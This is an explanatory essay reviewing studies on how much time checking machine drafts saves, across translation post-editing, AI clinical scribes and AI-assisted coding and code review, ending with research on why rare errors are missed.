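The Polish results depend on a few extreme values. With all jobs included, post-editing from English into Polish was 18% faster than translating. One of those jobs had a logged speed of 9,721 words per hour. That is close to the fastest anyone could read the source and the draft, and the post-editor had also made edits. When Terribile removed the statistical outliers, the remaining 89% of post-editing jobs averaged 520 words per hour, compared with 544 for translation. She describes this as post-editing reducing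 speed in 89% of tasks, but those tasks were slower only on average, and some of them must have been faster than a typical translation.

The 66% also does not isolate the effect of giving a translator a machine draft. Project managers chose case by case which texts went to post-editing, and these were typically well-structured and often repetitive. Only 22% of the linguists who translated also did post-editing, so the two averages come from partly different people. Revisers were 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although both were supposed to meet the same standard. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or that some revisers took them less seriously.

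Whether post-editing makes working time less predictable depends on the unit. In words per hour, the middle half of the post-editing jobs was spread 87% more widely than the middle half of the translation jobs. In hours per 1,000 words, it was spread 34% less widely. The results differ because an increase in speed saves less time when the work is already fast. Going from 300 to 400 words per hour saves 50 minutes on 1,000 words, while going from 1,000 to 1,400 saves 17. Hours per 1,000 words is the more useful figure for planning a deadline.

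Terribile also tested whether the number of edits predicts speed. TranslateMedia used a measure similar to HTER, but counted characters instead of words. Speed and edits to the machine draft had a rank correlation of −0.37. This means, roughly, that in a random pair of post-editing jobs, the more heavily edited one was slower about two times in three. When she included edits to old translations from the database, the correlation weakened to −0.19, or about three times in five. For this reason, Terribile has asked companies not to pay post-editors by the amount they change.

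*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of different texts with a controlled experiment in which 18 professional translators, three for each of six target languages, worked on the same short English documents. For each document in each language, one translator worked from scratch, another post-edited a Google Translate draft from 2021, and the third post-edited a draft from mBART-50, a weaker open-source system. The translators rotated through these conditions across documents.

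| Target language | From scratch, words per minute | Median gain with Google drafts | Median gain with mBART-50 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 32% | 23% |

Post-editing was faster in every language with both systems, but the gain ranged from negligible to more than double the speed. mBART-50 had similar amounts of training data for all six languages, so its column is the fairer comparison between languages. It helped most with Italian and Dutch, which are related to English and have fairly simple word forms. It helped little with Arabic and Turkish, whose words take many forms, and not much more with Ukrainian. With only three translators per language, some of these differences may be due to the individual translators rather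 than the languages.

Translators left about a quarter of the Google sentences untouched in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Even so, the Ukrainian translators worked at a median of 12.3 words per minute with the drafts, up from 8.0 without them. By the break-even formula, checking and repairing a sentence together must have taken less time than translating it, so most of the repairs must have been short. The invented repair time of 50 seconds was much too long for these drafts.

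All 18 translators were faster with machine-translated drafts, but four believed they had been slower. Sarti and colleagues suggest that people remember the worst drafts rather than the typical ones. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the finished translations, so some of the gain in speed could have come from lower standards.

Zouhar and colleagues asked whether better translation systems save editors more time. They had 15 professionals edit Czech machine translations of eight English documents, 99 lines in all. The translations came from 13 systems, including 11 versions the team had trained to different levels of quality. They ranked the systems by BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one.

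| Draft | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 3.17 |
| Fastest machine draft | 36.4 | 4.10 |
| Google | 37.6 | 4.52 |
| System with the lowest BLEU | 25.4 | 5.13 |
| None (translation from scratch) | – | 6.00 |
| Microsoft | 33.1 | 6.02 |
| Best of the team's own systems by BLEU | 37.4 | 6.45 |
| Slowest machine draft | 35.7 | 8.25 |

Editors made fewer changes to drafts from better systems, but they didn't reliably finish sooner. For six of the 13 systems, including some with the highest BLEU scores, correcting the draft took longer than translating the text from scratch. Each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.04 more seconds of correction per word across all the systems, but 0.51 fewer seconds among the top eight. Zouhar and colleagues caution against trusting either figure.

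Five years earlier, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had found a clear relationship, with each extra BLEU point saving 0.16 seconds per word. But they used an older kind of translation software and deliberately made it worse by removing training data, so the steps in quality were large and even. Most of the systems in the Czech study were good and similar in quality. The Arabic results in *DivEMT* fit this explanation, because Google's BLEU score was twice mBART-50's (34 against 17) and the difference in time was also large.

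Differences between editors were probably another reason. In the Czech study, only one editor worked on each system's version of a document, so a few slow editors could lower a good system's ranking. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found bigger differences between translators (2.9 to 6.4 seconds per word) than between systems (4.1 to 5.0). *QE4PE* (2025) also suggests that the editor matters. In that experiment, highlighting likely errors did not by itself predict editing time. A statistical model accounted for 93% of the variation in editing times when it included the identity of the translator and the segment, and 41% when it did not.

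In the Czech study, correcting drafts didn't produce worse texts than translating from scratch. Revisers rated the errors in each sentence, and the average severity was 0.61 for translations from scratch and 0.51 over all the texts. But bad drafts do seem to make the edited text worse. In the Spanish study, about one sentence in four from the worst system still fell below the usual industry standard after editing.

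### Correcting drafts by large language models

There is less evidence about drafts from LLMs. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four professional literary translators work from English into Italian on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is full of invented words. Each translated one passage from scratch and post-edited drafts of three others. The drafts came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, a small open model that the team had trained further on fiction.

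| Starting point | Total time in minutes | HTER | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 draft | 64 | 54% | 26.5 |
| Adapted Mistral-7B draft | 87 | 71% | 24.9 |
| No draft | 116 | – | 25.5 |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 120 | 52% | 20.1 |

GPT-4's drafts cut the time by almost half, but GPT-3.5's drafts saved no time. (According to the article's text, translating from scratch was slowest, but in its table, editing GPT-3.5's drafts took slightly longer.) The translators changed about the same proportion of the words (HTER) in both sets of drafts, so the edits to GPT-3.5's drafts must have been harder to make. The Mistral drafts needed the most edits but still took less time to correct than GPT-3.5's, so HTER was almost useless for predicting how long these translators would take.

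Four people is a very small sample, and each passage appeared only once in each condition. The editing tools also let translators read the text before the timer started, so the total times probably leave out some of their thinking.

*Machine translation for language access in government settings* reports a larger experiment on more ordinary material. Its 27 professional translators translated legal documents from English into Spanish, post-edited drafts by GPT-4, DeepL and Google Translate, and judged translations. Post-editing took significantly less time than translating, and the finished texts were of similar quality. GPT-4's raw drafts scored higher than those of the two specialised translation systems.

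Both experiments used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the best current models probably write better drafts. Those drafts should need fewer and shorter repairs. Checking time will fall only if translators decide to check less, or if they have some way to tell where checking less is safe.

### The 25% threshold

A translator who changes enough of a draft is writing a new translation. In *Comparing Post-editing based on Four Editing Actions against Translating with an Auto-Complete*, do Carmo (2020) sets the threshold at edits amounting to more than 25% of the words in a segment.

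The 25% limit comes from databases of past translations, where software scores the similarity between an old source sentence and the new one as a percentage. The industry counts matches as usable from about 75%, and do Carmo subtracted that from 100% to get 25%. But the database figure measures how similar two source sentences are, while the editing figure measures how much two versions of a translation differ. Two source sentences can differ by one word and still need very different translations, so there is no obvious reason why the two limits should add up to 100%.

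In a workshop in January 2017, do Carmo studied how 50 translators edited machine translations from English into European Portuguese. They edited 8,565 segments in two experimental interfaces. The average edit rate was exactly 25%, but 34% of the segments were above the threshold, and the share was 53% for a catalogue of office supplies. If the threshold is right, the work on about a third of the segments was translation, though the translators would have called it post-editing.

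The experiment had no condition in which people translated from scratch, so it can't show whether work above the threshold resembles translation in time or effort. The literary experiment partly tests this. GPT-4's drafts ended up with an HTER of 54%, more than twice the threshold. Castaldo and colleagues report that translations from scratch differed from a reference translation by 66% on the same measure. So the translators had moved far from the draft's wording, as do Carmo's definition would suggest, yet they needed little more than half the time of a fresh translation. Even a draft that a translator mostly rewrites may help by settling what the sentence means, offering some vocabulary and giving the translator something to react against. GPT-3.5's drafts had a similar HTER, 52%, but saved no time, so a threshold based on the number of edits would not distinguish the two sets.

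The edit rate can also overstate the work needed to correct a short sentence. In the memoir from the earlier sections, the translator has to change *Le coffre était plein* to *La malle était pleine*. The only error is the wrong kind of trunk, but the article and the adjective have to agree with the new noun. Three of the four words change, so the edit rate is 75% for a repair that takes a few seconds. Similarly, do Carmo noticed that five segments in the workshop had average edit rates above 50%, and only two of them had more than six words.

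The threshold is still useful as a warning. A company that sees edit rates of 50% across a whole manual has good reason to doubt that the machine drafts are helping. It also has good reason to time some translators with and without them.

### Traces of the draft in the corrected text

A corrected translation can be free of errors and still follow the machine's wording more closely than a translator would have chosen. Researchers call these traces of the machine's output *post-editese*.

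An example from *DivEMT* shows how traces of a machine draft can survive correction. The English sentence is "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The Italian who translated it from scratch wrote that inland waterways can be *un ottimo punto di partenza da cui organizzare una vacanza* ("an excellent starting point for organising a holiday"). The machine draft had *un buon tema per fondare una vacanza* ("a good theme to found a holiday"). The post-editor changed only *per fondare*, replacing it with *su cui basare* ("on which to base"). The result is correct, but it keeps the slightly odd idea of a holiday with a theme, which the other translator had dropped.

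The Vietnamese post-editor, by contrast, discarded most of the draft and wrote that travelling by inland waterway is not a bad idea for a holiday. Whether traces of the machine translation survive depends on how much the editor is willing to change. The standard advice to keep as much of the draft as possible encourages editors to leave these traces in.

Studies of older neural systems suggest that machine drafts influence the translations people make by correcting them. According to Castaldo and colleagues, Castilho and Resende found in 2022 that post-edited texts had features closer to those of the machine output than to those of human translations. In the same year, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral found that literary translations from scratch were consistently more creative than post-edited ones, and that the machine drafts constrained the translators' creativity.

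In the *Oryx and Crake* experiment, by contrast, texts based on GPT-4 and translations from scratch scored almost the same for creativity. Two linguists marked the places in the English that called for creativity, such as wordplay and striking images, and counted how often the Italian departed from a literal translation there. Castaldo and colleagues multiplied that proportion by an automatic quality score, so that creative mistranslations would score lower than successful creative translations. The texts based on GPT-4 scored 26.5 and the translations from scratch 25.5.

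The scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The quality scores were nearly identical for all four sets of texts (0.83 to 0.85), so almost all the difference between the scores comes from the linguists' count. The linguists agreed well on where the creative departures were, but only moderately on what kind each one was, even after revising their guidelines. GPT-3.5's drafts led to a clearly lower score of 20.1, so the older finding may still hold for weaker drafts.

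A high score also doesn't rule out post-editese. The linguists looked for departures from the English, and a post-edited text can keep departures that GPT-4 made. If GPT-4's solution was good, the translator had no reason to replace it, and the Italian reader gets GPT-4's idea rather than the translator's. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the corrected texts with the drafts as well as with the novel.

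Sometimes a bad draft led to more creative work. When the models didn't produce an Italian equivalent for one of Atwood's invented words, the translators had to make up their own.

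## The cost of checking clinical notes and software code

A translator can check a machine draft against the source text, sentence by sentence. Doctors and programmers now receive such drafts too, but they compare them with other things, which changes how much work checking takes.

### Source text, memory and test suite

An *AI scribe* is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The doctor can check the note from memory or against the recording.

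Checking a note against the recording is thorough but slow. Replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency physicians without a scribe spent an average of 254 seconds per patient on documentation, a little over four minutes. At that rate, a full check would take more than three times as long as writing the note, so even a perfect draft would waste time. Reading a transcript might take nine minutes, which is still longer than writing the note. Scribes can therefore save time only if doctors check mostly from memory.

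Programmers have an advantage over doctors and translators because they can run the draft. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Once someone has written the tests, running them takes almost no effort. A person still has to read the code to check anything the tests don't cover.

| Draft | What the checker compares it with | Cost of comparing | What the comparison can miss |
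|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Source text | Seconds for every sentence | Ambiguities and mistakes in the source |
| Clinical note | Memory of the consultation | Little more than reading the note | Whatever the doctor has forgotten |
| Clinical note | Recording | Often more than writing the note | Things nobody said aloud |
| Code | Test suite | Almost nothing per run | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
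| Code | A reviewer's knowledge of the software | Minutes to hours per change | Effects on parts the reviewer doesn't know |

### Minutes saved by AI scribes

The first randomised trials of AI scribes appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports one with 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly gave a third of the physicians Microsoft's DAX Copilot and a third Nabla, while the rest worked as usual. Over two months, Nabla users' time spent on notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users' time fell by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

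These averages include many notes that the physicians wrote unaided, because they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's whole effect came from the visits in which it ran, it cut the time for those notes by about a third. That is close to the 28% in the emergency department study, where physicians with a scribe saved 73 seconds per patient after adjustment for differences between the visits. But the emergency physicians weren't randomised, and both figures overstate the software's benefit if physicians used it mainly where they expected it to help.

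The other *NEJM AI* trial, at the University of Wisconsin, had a stepped-wedge design. Every group eventually gets the tool, but they start at different, randomly chosen times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* puts the saving at 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, for the trial's 66 practitioners, who produced more than 71,000 notes. In a comment reposted by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, put the savings across the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He warned that some of these may be overestimates because they rely on activity data from the health-record software.

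A much larger, non-randomised study points to a similar amount. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises Rotenstein and colleagues' comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Documentation time per eight scheduled hours fell by 16.0 minutes more for adopters than for the other clinicians.

Doctors may believe that AI scribes save them much more time than software logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, high users saved 13.6 minutes a day according to the logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most of the providers reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The gap may be wider across all users, since high users should have saved the most.

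Time may also be the wrong measure of what doctors gain. In the UCLA trial, DAX users reported a task load about 40 points lower than the control group's on a 400-point scale, though they spent hardly any less time in notes. In post-editing terms, a scribe may reduce cognitive effort more than temporal effort. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, who co-wrote the five-institution study, thinks the time savings there were too small to fully explain the changes in burnout. However, doctors know whether they have a scribe, so their answers may partly reflect what they hoped for.

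Reviews that pool the studies give different estimates of the benefit. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis in which documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.93. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that documentation time fell by only 0.24, with an interval ranging from a large decrease to a substantial increase. Both papers describe the evidence as weak.

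How much time an AI scribe saves depends on which product a hospital buys. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians use two products in random order, and one saved more time than the other. The saving also depends on what the software replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison by Morey and colleagues of Abridge, an AI scribe, with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Abridge's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. Physicians also typed more of the note themselves and spent longer on it when they used Abridge. Human scribes leave doctors less to correct, but hospitals have to pay them a salary.

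### Errors on the page and omissions

Some errors in scribes' drafts are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples from a Dutch-language clinic. The software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reports no fun. Another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. The cardiologists caught that line, which stands out because cardiologists don't usually give such advice, but it would have looked normal in an oncologist's note.

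A scribe can also attribute a remark to the wrong person or add something nobody said. The doctor at least has a chance to spot these errors because they appear in the note, for example as a symptom the doctor doesn't remember.

The frequency of errors is harder to establish. The UCLA physicians rated how often they had noticed clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and their ratings averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". They reported one mild adverse event. These ratings cover only the errors physicians noticed, so careless checking improves the software's score. In the Wisconsin trial, according to Consultant360, the notes averaged between 3.97 and 4.99 out of five on each aspect of quality. Notes could average this high even if an occasional one contained a dangerous mistake.

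Omissions need to be considered separately because a doctor can't find them just by reading the note. Suppose a patient mentions on her way out that her mother once reacted badly to an anaesthetic, and the draft leaves this out. Every statement in the note is true, and the note looks complete. The doctor will notice the omission only if she remembers the remark, and she may not after a day with 20 patients.

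A translator who carefully compares a draft with its source will find a missing sentence, because the sentence in the source has no counterpart in the draft. This method doesn't work for clinical notes, even when there is a transcript, because a note is a summary and the software is supposed to leave out most of the conversation. The person checking the note has to judge whether each omission matters.

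The length of the notes doesn't show how much correction they need either. One emergency department study in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* found that notes got shorter with a scribe, which could mean better editing or lost information. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes several studies in which notes got longer while doctors spent less time on them. Longer notes may omit less, but they leave doctors more text to check in less time.

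Notes that doctors write themselves have gaps too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. A fair test would therefore compare doctors' notes and automated notes with recordings of the same consultations and count what each leaves out. Such a test is slow because someone has to listen to the recordings, which is also why doctors don't check notes this way. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the effects of omissions on patient safety among the questions that still need research.

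### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

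Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The 19% comes from times that the developers reported themselves for each task, so they drew the wrong conclusion despite having the data. The error is understandable because nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who has just finished one in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

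The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent at least some time checking the rest and got no usable code from them. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Screen recordings show that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 of the 119 minutes. The developers also spent time writing instructions and waiting for output. Together, these activities took more time than the developers saved on writing code and looking things up.

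There is moderate evidence that AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This fits the break-even formula, because someone who can do a job quickly from scratch can spend only a little time checking a draft before losing time overall. One developer using an unfamiliar feature of his version-control software thought AI had saved him three hours. He may have been as wrong about the amount as the others were, but someone new to a task does have more time to save.

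METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers this data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR believes AI was speeding up these developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell by how much.

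The first trial may have had some of the same bias. One of its participants writes, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that he didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the 19% slowdown applies to experts doing fairly small, well-defined tasks with early-2025 tools, and isn't a reliable figure for programming today.

Some developers in the second trial also found it hard to report how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself) wrote their code. A developer running several agents at once can still read only one agent's code at a time.

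### When writing gets cheaper than reviewing

In most software teams, a developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the product. If AI reduces the work of writing code but not the work of reviewing it, pull requests should pile up waiting for review.

Suppose a team of ten has 400 working hours a week, and each change takes four hours to write and one to review. The team can finish 80 changes, with 80 hours of reviewing. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the team could finish 200 changes, but it would spend half its week on reviews instead of a fifth. If it still spends only 80 hours on reviews, it can either review 80 changes for an hour each or merge 200 after 24 minutes of review each. Even if writing took no time, the team could review at most 400 changes a week for an hour each.

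In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

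| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The shares in the table therefore don't show how much work people did. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, even though their share nearly halved. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew to about nine times its earlier level.

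He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The data don't show whether much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary or the damage takes longer to appear, since these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

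The doubling in output also cannot all be credited to AI, because the developers chose when to adopt the tools. The more conservative estimate of the effect is 1.46 times the earlier output. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

Data from other companies looks worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Faros has a commercial interest in showing that companies need better measurement, but its figures include incidents, which the single-company study could not count.

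Human review is also less common in the most automated public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The median gap between these and AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. For contributors classed as operators of fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from the contributors themselves.

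More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, even when reviewers keep up. He and colleagues point out that their checks don't measure how much the added code accomplishes. A release can contain any number of changes, and a company may have no use for more releases. Faster reviewing also wouldn't increase demand for the software.

### What tests and machine reviewers miss

The bottleneck argument assumes that reviewing will keep taking a lot of human effort. Automated tests are the obvious way to reduce that effort, and METR (2026) measured how much they leave for people to find. It had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that judges fixes by automated tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written the fixes, and they would have merged only about half of those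 that passed the tests.

That figure already accounts for how strict and inconsistent maintainers are. They also reviewed 47 fixes written by people, all of which their projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. Some of the AI's rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

The fixes came from models released up to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike a human developer, the AI also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' objections. So the experiment is better evidence about what tests miss than about what AI can eventually produce.

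Tests miss even more errors when the author of the code also writes them. Suppose a library asks for software that charges a fee "after 30 days", meaning from day 31. The AI takes this to mean from day 30 and writes both the code and the test that way. The test passes because it checks the code against the same misreading.

A second AI model can review the change, but it may misread "after 30 days" the same way the first model did. If the first model gets 10% of changes wrong, the reviewer misses 20% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, 2% of changes go through with an error. If the reviewer tends to misread the same sentences and so misses 80% of the first model's errors, 8% do. The reviewer may do very well in a test on errors from other sources and still be of little use here. A person can also share the first model's misreading, but someone who works at the library probably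 won't.

AI reviewers also produce comments that people have to check. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. The survey found no evidence that AI review removes the problem of having too much to review, and developers who use it still report that problem. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI review because they have too much to review, which would explain this result. AI review may well help them, but not enough to solve the problem.

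### Where the comparison with translation fails

The break-even formula compares one person's time with and without a draft. In a software team, the author can save an hour but add 40 minutes to a reviewer's work, and will notice only the hour saved. At the company with the productivity target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. Translation agencies also use a second reader, but Terribile's revisers worked faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, so the time saved in translation wasn't lost in revision.

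A source text also specifies the result more fully than a request for software does. The English memoir contains everything that the French version should contain, so the translator can check the translation sentence by sentence. A bug report may be only two lines long, and the reviewer has to work out what the software should do in cases that the report doesn't mention, and whether the change is a good idea at all. Tests reduce the work of checking only after someone has made those decisions.

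A doctor differs from people who check translations or code because she took part in the conversation that the software summarises. She may know what a patient meant by a vague remark, which she couldn't learn from the recording. But her memory is her best evidence, and it fades within hours, while a source text or a test suite will be the same next week.

Errors in code and clinical notes can also spread further than errors in translation. If a translator misses a mistranslation of *le coffre*, the error usually affects only that sentence. Other programmers build on faulty code, so a repair that would have taken minutes during review can take days a year later. But a team that notices a bad change quickly can often undo it at once, which a publisher can't do with a printed book. When a clinical note contains an error, the next doctor may rely on it for a prescription or copy it into a new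 note.

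## Why rare errors are harder to find than frequent ones

The break-even formula assumes that a person who checks a draft finds every error in it. Real checkers miss some errors, and the share they miss is called the *miss rate*. A translator who corrects 45 of the 50 errors in a draft has a miss rate of 10%.

In many experiments, people miss a larger share of whatever they are looking for when there is less of it to find. This casts doubt on the common expectation that a better system needs less checking, which assumes that people find a constant share of errors, so that fewer remain in the finished text when the system makes fewer.

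### When a better draft leaves more errors

Suppose someone checks a machine translation of 1,000 sentences, none of which contains more than one error. If a share *p* of the sentences contain an error and the checker misses a share *m* of those errors, 1,000 × *p* × *m* errors remain after checking. The rates in this table are invented.

| Faulty sentences | Miss rate | Errors in the draft | Errors found | Errors left |
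|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| 4% | 40% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 2% | 40% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The 4% draft has 260 fewer errors than the 30% draft before checking but one more afterward, because the error rate falls by a factor of 7.5 while the checker's miss rate rises by a factor of 8. Starting with fewer errors leaves fewer in the finished text only if the miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls, as it does with the 2% draft.

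Making the draft more accurate must eventually improve the checked text, because a checker can't miss more than 100% of the errors. The 30% draft still had 15 errors after checking. A draft with fewer than 1.5% faulty sentences starts with fewer than 15 errors, so it ends up with fewer even if the checker finds none of them.

The checker finds fewer errors per hour as the error rate falls. At 25 seconds per sentence, reading 1,000 sentences takes about seven hours. She finds an error every minute and a half in the draft with a 30% error rate, but only one every 35 minutes in the draft with a 2% error rate.

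She may also damage sentences that were correct. If she spoils one correct sentence in 100, she adds about ten errors to the 2% draft and leaves eight of the original ones, so seven hours of work reduce the total from 20 to 18. If she spoils two in 100, the text has about 28 errors and would have been better without her. Checking improves a text only when

*p*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*f*

where *f* is the share of correct sentences that the checker spoils. With a poor draft, the left side is so large that nobody needs to worry about *f*.

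### Searching for things that are rarely there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They also decided much faster that a picture had no tool when tools were rare. Psychologists call the rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed 46% of the rare targets.

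These results show that the miss rate rises as targets become rarer, but not that people miss more targets in total. If 500 of 1,000 pictures contain tools, a 7% miss rate gives 35 misses. If only ten contain tools, a 30% miss rate gives three. The total falls because the tools became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold. My invented example of the 4% draft depended on a much steeper rise.

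Part of the effect is reasonable behaviour. Suppose a blurred shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a picture with a tool as in one without. If half the pictures have tools, the probability that this one does is 20/21, or about 95%. If only one picture in 100 has a tool, the probability is about 17%. Someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible should say "tool" in the first case and "no tool" in the second. This is a bad policy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with bombs and tumours.

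If people demand stronger evidence for rare targets, they should also raise fewer false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that they usually do, and that they also give up searching sooner. Cox compares this with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a target as clear examples become scarce. A post-editor with very good drafts could plausibly skim past a wrong noun, or she could start replacing good synonyms and so raise *f*.

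Habit is another possible cause. Someone who has pressed the "no" key 90 times in a row may press it again before they finish looking. People could catch such mistakes when researchers let them take back their last answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation in some circumstances, but hasty key presses can't be the only cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers made to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, which also produced more false alarms.

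The latest proposed explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 pictures for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the pictures for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the pictures, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They made more mistakes when their minds had wandered. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding the frequency of the T usually did little to improve its predictions.

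Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, partly because models without a direct effect fitted only slightly better in some analyses. Their timing data also supports this view. People in the 10% group decided more quickly that there was no T, whereas mind wandering slowed that decision, so mind wandering can't explain why people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. They also suspect that their questions kept people more alert than usual, in which case boredom matters more in ordinary work than in the experiment.

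### Common errors and rare ones in the same text

A checker who regularly finds errors can still be bad at finding rare ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied rare targets using data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these ultra-rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for targets that appeared more than 1% of the time.

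According to Mitroff, people miss rare items more often because they adjust their search to how often each item appears. Cancer is rare in mammograms, and any single sign of it is rarer still. Architectural distortion, a change in the normal pattern of breast tissue, shows up in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

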